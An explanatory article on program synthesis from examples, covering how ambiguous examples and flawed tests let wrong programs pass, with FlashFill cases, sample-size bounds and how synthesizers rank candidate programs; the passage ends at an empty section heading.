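# Ambiguous examples and synthesized programs that pass the tests but are wrong

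## What is a program made from examples, and how can it pass them all and still be wrong?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification may be a logical formula, a description in ordinary language, a set of tests, or a few examples that pair an input with the output the user wants. Synthesis from input-output examples is called programming by example (PBE). The survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) contrasts a synthesizer with a compiler. A compiler translates code that a programmer has already worked out in full, while a synthesizer searches a space of possible programs for one that satisfies the specification.

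Many early synthesizers worked by deduction. The user wrote a complete formal specification, a theorem prover constructed a proof from it, and the system extracted a program from the proof that met the specification by construction. But writing the specification often took as much work as writing the program, so researchers turned to examples, which people with no programming experience can supply. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes programming by example as simpler and friendlier for that reason. However, a list of examples covers only the inputs on the list, whereas a formal specification can cover every possible input. The synthesizer has to decide some other way what the program should do with the remaining inputs.

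### FlashFill

The first mass-market product of this kind was FlashFill, which Microsoft introduced in Excel 2013. The user types the result she wants next to the first row or two of a column of data, and Excel fills in the remaining rows. Gantenbein's example, in *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, is a column of Social Security numbers without hyphens. When the user types 123-45-6789 beside 123456789, Excel reformats the whole column. Current versions of Excel for Windows turn the feature on by default.

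The design came out of a study of Excel help forums. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes an exchange in which a user wanted to extract a number of the form 865-000-0000 from untidy rows of text. In her first examples the number came straight after a square bracket, so the forum expert wrote a program that took the twelve characters after the first "]". When she ran it, it failed on a row with no bracket. The expert's second program found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right. It failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY, whose hyphen came before those in the number. The user accepted the results of a third program, which searched for the whole pattern of characters and hyphens. Each program fitted every example the expert had seen when he wrote it, and the user found the first two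 errors only because she checked other rows.

FlashFill takes over the expert's part by searching for a program in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of task. The DSL limits which programs the system can find. Programs in Gulwani's language can copy the text between two positions, insert fixed text, join pieces together, repeat a step, and choose between cases based on a pattern in the input. Even within those limits, a great many programs usually fit a single example (millions, in one case that Gulwani, Polozov and Singh mention), so the system ranks them and runs the top one.

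The user still has to check the other rows herself, and FlashFill does little to help. It writes plain text into the cells and shows no program. John Walkenbach, known for his Excel textbooks, warned early on: "It's a great concept, but it can also lead to lots of bad data." He added that most of the extracted data would be fine, but that users might miss exceptions unless they examined the results very carefully. Mayer, Soares and colleagues quote his warning in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*. They built an alternative interface, FlashProg, and found that people made fewer errors when it let them browse the candidate programs or asked them questions.

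Excel Easy's tutorial *Flash Fill in Excel* shows a small failure of the kind Walkenbach had in mind. Each cell in a column of text contains a number, and the only example given is 130. FlashFill extracts the whole numbers correctly, but for decimals it returns only the digits after the point. A rule like "take the last run of digits" would fit the example and produce the same errors. Once the user corrects one cell to 26.2, FlashFill extracts the other decimals correctly too.

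### One example, four programs

Suppose a user has a long column of names and wants a column of initials. She supplies one example, in which "Ada Lovelace" becomes "AL". At least four short programs fit this example but give different outputs for other names.

| Program | Ada Lovelace (the example) | Grace Hopper | Vincent van Gogh | Ursula K. Le Guin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: return all capital letters | AL | GH | VG | UKLG |
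| P2: return the first letters of the first and last words | AL | GH | VG | UG |
| P3: return the first character and the character after the first space | AL | GH | Vv | UK |
| P4: always return "AL" | AL | AL | AL | AL |

The user wants P2, so P2 is the intended program, the one that does what she wants on every input that matters, whether or not she wrote it down. The names themselves don't make P2 correct, since another user might treat "Le Guin" as a single surname and want "UL", which none of the four programs returns. Gulwani and colleagues add that people often do not imagine the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer, so the user may not have decided what she wants for the odder names until she sees an output she dislikes.

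All four programs are consistent, meaning that each gives the required output on every example supplied, here just one. P1, P3 and P4 are still wrong, because each gives a different output from P2 on at least one name in the column. These three are test-passing wrong programs. They overfit, meaning that they fit the supplied example in a way that does not carry over to other inputs.

P4, the crudest of them, stores the expected answer and computes nothing. A second example, "Grace Hopper" gives "GH", would rule it out, but a slightly longer program could check for each of the two names and return its stored answer. Code that recognises particular test inputs and returns their expected answers is called special-casing, and it can satisfy any finite list of examples if the language allows it. A DSL with no fixed text could not express P4, but one with no way to refer to the last word could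 not express P2, so a synthesizer confined to it could only fail or return a wrong program.

P1 and P3 are less obviously bad, and both have turned up in practice. Gulwani gives P1 as the correct solution to a different task, in which the user wants abbreviations. It turns "International Conference on Software Engineering" into "ICSE", dropping the lower-case "on" as intended.

Excel itself has proposed P3. Microsoft has since released a successor to FlashFill called Formula by Example. *More on Formula by Example* (Solodkin, 2023) explains that it uses the same search-and-rank technology but gives the user a readable formula instead of static text. When Hurst (2025), in *Formula by Example*, typed three sets of initials, Excel offered a formula that joins the leftmost character to the first character after the first space. This formula would not work on a column that included Vincent van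 Gogh. Hurst advises readers to check that the formula will work for all possible entries in the column.

The remaining names in the table can serve as held-out tests, which are kept from the synthesizer and used only to judge its result. Only P4 fails on "Grace Hopper". P3 and P4 both fail on "Vincent van Gogh", but P1 passes because "van" begins with a small letter. Only "Ursula K. Le Guin" distinguishes P2 from all three other programs. The two longer names are off-distribution inputs, meaning a kind of input the examples did not represent, since the user's one example was a plain two-word name. P1 and P3 would pass even a thousand held-out names like "Grace Hopper".

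Excel sometimes shows that an input is unlike the user's examples. Microsoft's training course for Excel 2013 demonstrates FlashFill on a list where some people have no middle name or initial. FlashFill does not handle those rows until the user supplies an example of one, but such a gap is easier to spot than a plausible wrong answer.

Some wrong programs give the right output for all the data at hand. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to add up the page visits for links in a directory called "pictures", and gave examples in which the output was the visit count for those links and zero for all others. The tool got every row right, which surprised Gulwani because the language had no built-in token for the word "pictures". The program was counting slashes, which worked for that week's list because every link in the pictures directory had six and no other link did. It would fail on any link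 elsewhere on the site that had six slashes.

### Unit tests as examples

Programmers more often state what they want in unit tests, short pieces of code that run a function on a chosen input and check the result. A test that checks that the initials of "Ada Lovelace" are "AL" gives the same information as the user's example, and P1 to P4 all pass it. A test that checks only that the output has two letters gives less information, because it rules out fewer programs.

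In automated program repair, a system searches for a change to faulty code that makes the tests pass, so the tests serve as the specification. Lyu and colleagues describe a repair as overfitting when it passes the given tests but not others, and the same description would fit the spreadsheet example.

When a language model writes the program, the tests usually come with a written description, and the model may or may not see the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects, hides them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of a bug report or feature request and the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the change does what the report asked for and that nothing else has broken. The description adds information that examples lack, but it can also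 conflict with the tests.

### Three sources of error

The simplest source of error is that the examples fit more than one program. If the only example is that "Ada Lovelace" gives "AL", no synthesizer could establish that the user wants P2. Gantenbein quotes Gulwani's illustration of a user who turns "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R.", where the final R could come from either name. Written descriptions can be ambiguous in the same way. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, discusses a task whose description has the program write to a file whose path follows a colon, but doesn't make clear what should happen when the path itself contains a colon. Many submissions did not support such paths. Yao and colleagues count this as a defect of the description, not of the submissions, which seems right.

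In other cases the description settles the matter and the tests omit it. Suppose the user had written "first letters of the first and last words" and then tested only "Ada Lovelace". P1 would still pass, but now it would violate a requirement that she had stated. Yao and colleagues put the relation in terms of sets. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the task description requires, and B(G) the behaviour of a correct reference solution. In a well-formed task

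B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G),

and a program that passes the tests is sure to agree with the task only on B(T). Errors can sit anywhere in the part of B(P) that lies outside it.

In one of their cases, the task was to assign values to selected positions of a list, including in reverse order. The submitted code went wrong when a list was assigned to a reversed copy of itself, but the official tests only used two separate lists. In another case, the tests compared the lengths of two pieces of compressed data and never tried to decompress either, so a submission passed by cutting off the end of its data until it was short enough, which left an invalid compressed file.

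Programs written by people can also pass the tests and still be wrong. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) re-examined human submissions to 106 problems from the programming-contest site AtCoder and confirmed 589 faulty programs that the official tests had accepted, across 74 of the problems.

The third source is mistaken tests. Gulwani encountered this when a spreadsheet user, giving examples of reformatted names, typed "Kimberley" where the input had "Kimberly". The tool could find no sensible rule that covered that row, so it set the row aside and prompted her to check whether she had meant "Kimberly".

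Faults in the tests for larger programs are harder to see. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, since these problems were chosen for being hard to pass. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation detail. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

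A mistaken test breaks the first inclusion in the formula above, because it checks for behaviour that the task does not require. This harms synthesis more than an omission does. When tests omit something, the intended program still passes along with some wrong ones, but a mistaken test may make the intended program fail. If it does, a synthesizer that accepts only programs consistent with the tests will never return the intended program, and more tests of the same quality would not help.

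A single benchmark, or even a single problem, can have both faults. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a SWE-bench task where a test rejects a reasonable fix for a crash because it requires a particular return value that the description does not state. In another case, the designated tests cover only a default sort order, so they accept a patch that breaks sorting when the caller specifies an order.

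*CodeAssay* (2026) audited the tests, descriptions and reference solutions of its own benchmark, then regraded 1,890 programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9.0%). Of these, 83 had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. The other 87 had failed the old tests but passed the new ones, because the audit also removed tests that a correct solution could not satisfy.

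## How many wrong programs fit the examples, and how many examples would rule them out?

In a small enough case, we can count the possible programs. Suppose a shop decides whether to grant free delivery based on three yes/no facts: whether the customer is a member, whether the order is over £50, and whether it contains a sale item. These facts can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and a rule assigns a yes or no to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

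Each example fixes one row and halves the number of rules that fit. Five examples leave three of the eight rows open, so 2³ = 8 rules still fit, and seven of them are wrong. On any open row, four of these rules output yes and four output no, so the examples alone give no reason to expect one answer over the other. Ruling out every wrong rule takes all eight examples, which leaves no rows to predict.

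With ten yes/no facts, the table has 1,024 rows and there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible rules. Seeing 1,000 of the rows would still leave 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, rules that fit them all. When the inputs are text of any length, the table is infinite. Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that infinitely many functions then agree on any finite set of examples and disagree elsewhere.

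A lookup table fits any set of examples that never pairs one input with two different outputs. It treats each example as a special case and can return anything for other inputs. Even FlashFill's restricted language allows something close to a lookup table. Gulwani notes that his algorithm could trivially fit the examples by giving each its own branch, but that the result would not generalize. So the algorithm starts with one branch per example and merges branches when a single piece of code can serve both, aiming for as few branches as possible.

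### Storing more programs than anyone could list

FlashFill's language contains far fewer programs than there are functions on text, but it still offers many ways to do one small thing. Gulwani lists five programs that extract "706" from the phone number "425-706-7709":

- take the second number
- take the second-to-last run of letters or digits
- take whatever lies between the first hyphen and the last
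- take the first number with a hyphen on both sides
- take the first number that follows another number and a hyphen

Add a country code, so that the input is "1-425-706-7709", and the five programs return three different answers: "425", "706" and "425-706".

To compare such programs, a synthesizer has to keep track of them all, but there are too many to list individually. Version space algebra, a method from machine learning, solves this by storing a set of programs as combinations of shared parts. Mayer and colleagues explain it with the operator SubStr(s, p₁, p₂), which copies the part of the text s from position p₁ to position p₂.

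In the phone number, the copy has to start just before the 7 of "706". A program could describe that place in several ways, such as "after the first hyphen", "before the second number" or "before the fifth character". Suppose there are 20 descriptions of the start and 20 of the end. On this example, all the start descriptions give one position and all the end descriptions give another, so any start can go with any end, which makes 20 × 20 = 400 programs. The synthesizer stores the two lists, 40 parts in all, with a tag recording that every combination is valid. Mayer and colleagues call this structure a join. A union holds alternatives of different kinds, such as these 400 programs and one that prints the fixed text "706" without looking at the input. That brings the total to 401 programs in 41 parts.

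Most outputs consist of several pieces. One of Gulwani's examples turns "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709", which has 12 characters. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to cut 12 characters into consecutive pieces, but these cuts produce only 78 different pieces. The synthesizer works out once how to make each piece, then stores the pieces in a graph where every path from the start of the output to its end is one way to assemble it. One of the 2,048 cuts splits the output into three numbers and two hyphens. If each number has 400 extraction programs and each hyphen is fixed text, this cut alone yields 400³ = 64 million programs, built from 122 parts.

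When the user supplies another example, the synthesizer builds a structure for it and intersects that structure with the existing one, comparing the start descriptions and end descriptions separately. If 5 of the 20 start descriptions and 4 of the 20 end descriptions also fit the new example, 20 of the 400 programs remain. The synthesizer finds them without running any of the 400 separately.

The same arithmetic applies to programs that look things up in a table. *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (2012) describes a program that must match n columns to find the right row, and can match each column against a fixed string or any of m input cells. There are (m + 1)ⁿ such programs. With three input cells and five columns, each column has four choices, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 programs.

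Mayer and colleagues say that a typical session can leave up to 10³⁰ programs consistent with the user's examples. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) gives a lower figure for a version of the method with table lookups, whose data structures typically represented 10²⁰ programs in an average of 600 symbols. Either number is far too large for a person to read every program or for a computer to test them one at a time.

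These totals overstate the number of distinct mistakes, since many of the programs behave identically on every input. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) point out in *Programming Not Only by Example* that adding two steps that cancel out, such as reversing a list twice, produces a new program that no example can distinguish from the old one. Some of the 10³⁰ programs may be the intended program written differently.

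Even in a small language, a single example can leave many wrong programs. Peleg and colleagues built a synthesizer that chains together operations from a vocabulary of 12 to 25. For each of 14 tasks, they counted the chains that fitted the initial examples and were no longer than the correct one. There were 1,663 for finding the median of a list and 674 for finding the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. In the second task, the example string ended with its most frequent pair, "bd", so the synthesizer first proposed returning the last two characters. After another example, it proposed returning the second and third characters. After one more, it proposed skipping the first pair and returning the alphabetically earliest of the rest.

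### How many random examples are enough?

A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples sufficient to rule out all the seriously wrong programs. *SYNGUAR* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) takes this result from a 1987 paper by Blumer and co-authors.

Suppose the examples are drawn independently at random from the same source of inputs. A program's error rate is the probability that it gives the wrong output on one draw. Let ε be the highest error rate the user will accept. A program with an error rate of ε or more passes one example with probability at most 1 − ε, and passes n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.05, this bound is about 60% for 10 examples and 0.6% for 100.

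If there were only one wrong program to worry about, the calculation could stop there. To catch a single program that errs on 5% of inputs, with 98% confidence, takes 77 random examples. But the synthesizer might return any program that fits, so all the bad ones have to fail. Let H be the number of programs in the space. At most H of them are bad, and the chance that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most H(1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this sum is at most He^(−εn). The user picks a small probability δ of being misled, and requires the sum to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives

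n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every program that fits them all has an error rate below ε. The guarantee therefore holds whichever of these programs the synthesizer returns.

For H = 10³⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, ln H is 69.08 and ln(1/δ) is 3.91, so n is about 1,460. The table shows how n changes, with δ kept at 0.02.

| Programs in the space (H) | Error rate allowed (ε) | Random examples sufficient (n) |
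|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | 137 |
| 10²⁰ | 5% | 1,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 5% | 1,460 |
| 10³⁰ | 1% | 7,299 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.1% | 72,990 |

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the space, so a space ten billion times larger requires only 460 more. The error rate matters more, since halving it doubles the number of examples.

These numbers are all upper limits, because the derivation treats every program in the space as bad and adds up their chances of survival as if no two ever failed on the same example. In practice, one awkward input may rule out most of the programs.

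### Counting again as the examples arrive

Wang and colleagues use this in their tool, SynGuar, which recounts the programs that still fit after each example and applies the formula to them instead of the original space. The recount takes little computation because version space algebra lets the tool add counts across unions and multiply them across joins without listing any programs.

In SynGuar's worked case, the task is to separate the first four words of a string with commas, whatever characters separated them before. About 10⁴² programs fit the first example. The count drops to about 10²⁰ after two examples, 304,128 after four, and 864 after six, then falls slowly to 18 after twelve. The formula would have required 2,018 more examples if SynGuar had applied it after the first. With 18 programs left, it requires 137 more, for a total of 12 + 137 = 149.

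The 137 examples have to be new, because all 18 programs fit the first twelve by definition, so those twelve can't separate the accurate programs from the others. After two examples, the synthesizer returned a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because both strings happened to have a separator as their third character. It was still returning wrong programs after nine.

SynGuar also has to decide when to stop shrinking the space and start the final test. At ε = 0.05, each halving of the space reduces the final test by about 14 examples, so another example is worth collecting as long as it is likely to remove a fair share of the remaining programs. In the worked case, stopping after six examples would have required 214 more for the final test, or 220 in total. SynGuar can't predict how many programs the next example will remove, but Wang and colleagues prove that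 their stopping rule never uses more than twice as many examples as the best rule of its kind.

With the limits set at 5% error and 98% confidence, SynGuar needed an average of 197 examples for one synthesizer on 16 spreadsheet-style tasks. For a second synthesizer, it needed an average of 357 on 59 tasks from a synthesis competition, though 11 of those tasks took between 500 and 1,400. The programs were usually better than the certificate guaranteed. In 481 of 512 runs on the spreadsheet-style tasks, the program was equivalent to the intended one on all inputs, compared with only 176 when the same synthesizer used four random examples and no certificate.

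Users supply far fewer examples. Gulwani reports that FlashFill's prototype typically found the right program within one to four rounds. Gulwani, Harris and Singh tried their table-lookup version on more than 50 tasks, mostly from Excel help forums. One example was enough for 70% of the tasks, and no task needed more than three.

Those results don't contradict the formula, which gives a number of examples sufficient to make every survivor safe. A synthesizer that ranks the survivors well can return the right program with fewer examples, even when a vast number of wrong ones also fit. Its success then depends on the ranking, because three random examples are weak evidence that a program is right. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes three random examples 86% of the time, and one that is wrong on half of all inputs passes one time in eight. The researchers also knew the right program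 and could see when they had reached it, which an ordinary user can't do without checking the other rows.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The formula holds only if the examples are drawn at random, but people start with the top rows or the ones that are easiest to type. Gulwani concludes from the help forums that users cannot be expected to provide representative inputs at first. The user who wanted phone numbers extracted began with rows in which a bracket came before the number. If 30% of her rows had no bracket, the chance that ten random rows would all have a bracket was less than 3%. If she had picked ten rows because they resembled the first, all ten would have had a bracket, and the expert's faulty program would have passed on every one.

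Choosing examples deliberately can also help. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, an expert who knew the target program read each proposed program and picked examples to rule it out. The expert reached the right program within two to six proposals on every task, including the one where 1,663 chains had fitted at the start. The number of examples is therefore of little use without knowing where they came from, since a hundred near-copies may rule out fewer wrong programs than one well-chosen unusual example.

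A 5% error rate is also a poor standard for a spreadsheet. In a column of 1,000 rows, it allows 50 wrong cells on average. A user who supplied 197 outputs by hand to obtain SynGuar's certificate could still expect up to 40 errors in the remaining 803 rows, and those errors might well be concentrated in the unusual names or the foreign addresses. Lowering the limit to one error in 1,000 would require 6,803 random examples even if only 18 programs were left, which is more work than typing the whole column by hand. The method makes more sense when a computer supplies the outputs. In reverse engineering, one of the uses that Wang and colleagues have in mind, the original program can label hundreds of inputs with almost no effort.

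Finally, the guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the examples. Chan and Cotterell treat that source, the input distribution, as a separate part of the problem because it determines where the synthesized program has to agree with the intended one. The program that turns "Vincent van Gogh" into "Vv" makes no errors on ordinary two-word names, so a guarantee based only on such names would be correct. SynGuar's certificates have the same limit. Its spreadsheet-style tests used strings of 8 to 16 random characters with extra spaces, and an error rate of under 5% on those strings doesn't establish the error rate on a column of real names or addresses.

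### Richer languages

When too many programs fit the examples, an obvious remedy is to use a smaller language, but that may exclude the intended program along with the wrong ones.

*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) defines the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the language that fit the examples but violate the specification. This number is seven for the free-delivery rule when all 256 tables are allowed and five rows are known. Enlarging the language can never reduce it, because every wrong program that fitted before is still in the language and still fits.

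They also prove that, for any fixed number of examples, every learner will fail on some problem if the language is rich enough. The delivery table shows why. It has eight possible inputs and two possible outputs, so there are 16 possible single examples. A learner that always responds the same way to the same example makes one guess before it sees anything and one after each possible example, so it can guess at most 17 different rules. If the language can express 18 rules, there is at least one that the learner cannot find from a single example, however helpfully someone chooses that example. A learner with different guesses could find that rule but would miss another.

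To see whether this matters in practice, Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesizers on 180 tasks in six languages, each richer than the one before. The simplest language could only test whole numbers for equality, and the richest allowed arbitrary arithmetic. The tasks were to find loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true throughout a loop and help prove a program correct. A checker either proved each proposal right or returned a counterexample, which became a new example for the next round. The checker stops a wrong program that fits the examples from reaching the user, but each one requires another round.

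With a richer language, all five tools failed on some tasks that they had solved with a simpler one. When the researchers added multiplication by a constant, one tool failed on 21 tasks it had solved before. On another task, the simplest language could not express an answer. The next simplest led to an answer in 19 rounds and a third of a second, and the richest took 88 rounds and 68 seconds. In the richest language, the intermediate candidates included conditions such as x²y > 1, which fit the examples collected so far but were unrelated to the loop.

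However, overfitting was not the main reason for the slowdown. Padhi and colleagues compared one tool's successful runs on the same task in different languages. When the richer language was slower, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of cases, which suggests that the size of the search was the cause, and rose in 27%, which suggests overfitting.

Their remedy is to run several copies of the tool in parallel, each with a different language, and accept the first answer that passes the checker. All five tools failed less often this way. This is safe because the checker compares each answer with a full specification. A spreadsheet user has no such checker, and a small language might quickly give her a program that fits her examples but is wrong.

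SynGuar works through its languages in a similar order, and the more expressive ones need more examples. Its second synthesizer first tries programs without conditions, then programs with one condition, then two. On one task, 213 examples were enough to certify a program without conditions. Certifying a program from the one-condition language would have taken about 1,300, and from the two-condition language about 2,400, although the intended program was the same in all three cases.

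A smaller language is not always safer, though. Gulwani observes that an expressive language can sometimes fit the data with a simple program when a restricted language would need a complicated one. For example, a language that cannot express "last word" may still fit a column of names with many special cases, but those would be less likely to work on new names than a short rule that takes the last word.

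With a general-purpose language such as Python, nothing is left of the small-language remedy. Python can express every lookup table, and unless someone caps the length of the programs there are infinitely many of them, so ln H is infinite and the formula gives no number at all. Chan and Cotterell get round this with a prior, which assigns each program a probability before any examples arrive. In place of an equal share of the permitted risk δ, each program gets a share in proportion to its prior probability p. The shares still add up to no more than δ, and ln(1/p) takes the place of ln H:

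n ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If the prior gives the returned program a probability of one in a thousand and the program fits 217 random examples, we can be 98% confident that its error rate is at most 5%. The same guarantee requires 1,460 examples if the prior probability is 10⁻³⁰.

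## How does a synthesizer choose among the programs that fit?

Examples rule programs out, but they can't rank the ones that remain. A synthesizer chooses among those according to its inductive bias, and a prior is one form of this bias. Every synthesizer has some bias, even one that returns the first fitting program it finds, because the order of its search determines which program that is.

With fewer examples, the choice of program depends more on this bias. According to *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017), Microsoft refused to ship FlashFill until the tool could learn common tasks from a single example.

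### Hand-written rankings

FlashFill's prototype ranked programs by rules that its designer wrote by hand, on the principle that the simplest explanation is usually right. Among other things, the rules ranked a program higher if it joined fewer pieces, or if it copied text from the input instead of using fixed text. These two criteria conflict in the initials example from the first section, where "Ada Lovelace" becomes "AL". P4 consists of one piece, the fixed text "AL", whereas P2 joins two letters copied from the input.

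The preference for copying usually makes sense, because a long stretch of text rarely appears in both input and output by chance, but a single letter often does. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe a user who wanted to put "Mr." before each name in a column and gave the example of "Roger" becoming "Mr. Roger". The "M" has to be fixed text, but the "r" could come from "Roger". A program that copies the first letter in lower case fits the example but would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon".

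A rule that treats single letters as fixed text would solve this case but fail when a second user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", because the program then has to copy the "M" from the input. A hand-written ranking therefore needs exceptions, and each exception can make a task fail that used to work.

### The shortest program

A simpler rule is to return the shortest program that fits. The table shows short Python versions of the four initials programs, where `s` is the name.

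| Program | Python expression | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| P1: all capital letters | `"".join(filter(str.isupper,s))` | 30 |
| P2: first letters of the first and last words | `s[0]+s.split()[-1][0]` | 21 |
| P3: first character and the character after the first space | `s[0]+s[s.find(" ")+1]` | 21 |
| P4: always "AL" | `"AL"` | 4 |

P4 is by far the shortest. Adding "Grace Hopper" to "GH" as a second example still doesn't make P2 the shortest program that fits, because the 16-character expression `"AGLH"[s>"B"::2]` fits both examples. It takes every second letter of a stored text, starting from the second letter if the name sorts after "B" and from the first otherwise. As more examples arrive, a program that stores its answers generally has to grow, while P2 stays at 21 characters, so P2 will eventually be shorter. But length alone would still not separate P2 from P3, which is the same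 length.

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for capital letters, P1 would be shorter than P2, so the choice of language is part of the bias.

### Shortest descriptions and grid puzzles

The minimum description length principle counts the data as well as the program. It prefers the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of whatever someone would still have to write down to reconstruct the data D from it. A model that explains little is short but leaves a lot to write down.

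*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) applies this principle to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle demonstrates a hidden rule with an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Because the new grid is a held-out test, researchers can measure how often a program that fits all the demonstrations is still wrong.

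A MADIL model describes the input and output grids, including which parts of the output come from which parts of the input. With only about three demonstrations, there is little data to describe, so a search using the plain formula tends to stop at models that are too simple. Ferré therefore multiplies the second term, the data left unexplained, by a factor α, normally 100. Suppose a 10-bit model leaves 2 bits of data unexplained and a 40-bit model leaves none. With α = 1, the short model is chosen because its total is 12 and the long model's is 40. With α = 100, the long model is chosen because the short model's total rises to 210. If α is too high, the search may accept needlessly complex models that overfit.

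MADIL found a model that fitted every demonstration for 69 of the 400 evaluation puzzles, a set that Ferré had never looked at. Of these models, 57 were right on the test and 12 were wrong. To study the failures, he used a separate set of 400 training puzzles, which developers are allowed to examine, and found 21 where a model fitted the demonstrations but failed some or all of the tests. In most of them, MADIL had divided the grids wrongly and then found an elaborate expression that happened to compensate.

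Ferré calls these expressions "contrived and artificial" and says the principle should have penalised them heavily. He suggests revising both α and the lengths MADIL assigns to expressions. The risk was greater with fewer demonstrations and when the search allowed larger expressions, as expected from the counting arguments in the previous section.

A model can also include details that the demonstrations share only by chance. In one puzzle every grid has a black background, so a model that requires black fits perfectly, although the rule would work with any colour. MADIL's pruning step replaces such constants with unknowns wherever this doesn't make its predictions worse. MADIL also discards models that cannot describe the test input. When Ferré switched off both safeguards, MADIL no longer solved 6 of the 71 puzzles he used for this comparison. Language models have long since overtaken MADIL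 on ARC, but its mistakes are unusually easy to trace because it chooses by an explicit rule.

### Priors learned from programs

A synthesizer can learn from past tasks which programs people tend to want, instead of using preferences fixed in advance. Singh and Gulwani scored each candidate with a weighted sum of features such as the length of a copied piece, its share of the output, and how often its pattern occurs in practice. Training adjusted the weights so that at least one correct program scored above all the incorrect ones on as many tasks as possible. The order of the other programs doesn't matter, since FlashFill runs only the top one. On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, the learned ranking needed 1.48 examples on average, compared with 4.17 for the hand-written one, and it needed only one example for 74% of the tasks.

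Another method assigns a probability to each construct in the language, based on how often it occurs in programs for earlier tasks. A program's prior is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If a copied piece had a probability of 0.2 and a piece of fixed text 0.01, P2 would get 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and P4 only 0.01, even though P4 is shorter.

However, the same preference for copying can cause the "Mr. Roger" problem again. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* reports a case in PROSE, a Microsoft library that grew out of FlashFill and similar tools. Given an example that changes "Rebecca" to "Dr. Rebecca", PROSE turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver" because its hand-written ranking penalised fixed text and favoured the first character of the input. Replacing that ranking with a prior learned from the structure of programs produced the same error.

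They fixed this by scoring what a program does when it runs, as well as how it is written. The faulty program reads the "R" of "Rebecca" twice, once to make the "r" in "Dr." and once as part of the name. People rarely want a program that extracts overlapping pieces of text, so a penalty for overlaps was enough to lower its rank.

The system also uses each program's outputs on the rows the user has not filled in. In one column, the user's example added a missing bracket to "[CPT-00350". PROSE chose a program that always adds a bracket, which turned "[CPT-115]" into "[CPT-115]]". The new system preferred a longer program that adds a bracket only where one is missing, because that program's outputs all had the same form.

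For the column of initials, this approach would probably favour P2, because P2 always returns two capitals. P1 returns four letters for "Ursula K. Le Guin", and P3 returns a lowercase "v" for "Vincent van Gogh". P4's output never varies, which the system also treats as a sign of error. But a user who wanted abbreviations like "ICSE" would need P1, and a preference for uniform outputs would make the system less likely to choose it.

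A learned prior also depends on where the training tasks came from. Specialised languages have few real programs to learn from, so researchers often generate programs and inputs at random. *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (Clymo, Manukian et al., 2019) cites an earlier system for FlashFill-style tasks that reached 97% accuracy on synthetic examples but only 38% on real ones. The system had learned which programs its generator was likely to produce, and these evidently differed from the ones spreadsheet users want.

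### Language models as priors

Language models learn from code and text that people wrote for their own purposes, so they learn a lot about what people usually want. A common method is to sample many programs from a model, discard those that fail the examples, and choose from the rest. The more often the model produces a behaviour, the more likely that behaviour is to be chosen, so its frequency acts as a prior.

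Figures from Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, show how much this prior contributes. They had GPT-4o mini write 32 programs for each text-editing task, giving it one example and holding back four inputs. They kept 119 tasks where some of the fitting programs were right and others were wrong. A fitting program picked at random was right on all four inputs 66.6% of the time. When they merged programs with identical outputs and gave each distinct behaviour an equal chance, the figure dropped to 37.6%. The model had therefore written the correct behaviour more often than the wrong ones.

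A strong prior can leave out the right program altogether. When Lee and colleagues sampled 32 programs from the same prompt, they got an average of only 4.32 distinct behaviours on the text-editing tasks and 3.29 on a set of Python tasks. Having the model list several different algorithms before writing any code raised these averages to 6.65 and 7.20. The model's confidence in a program may also be miscalibrated.

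### Choosing by the outputs

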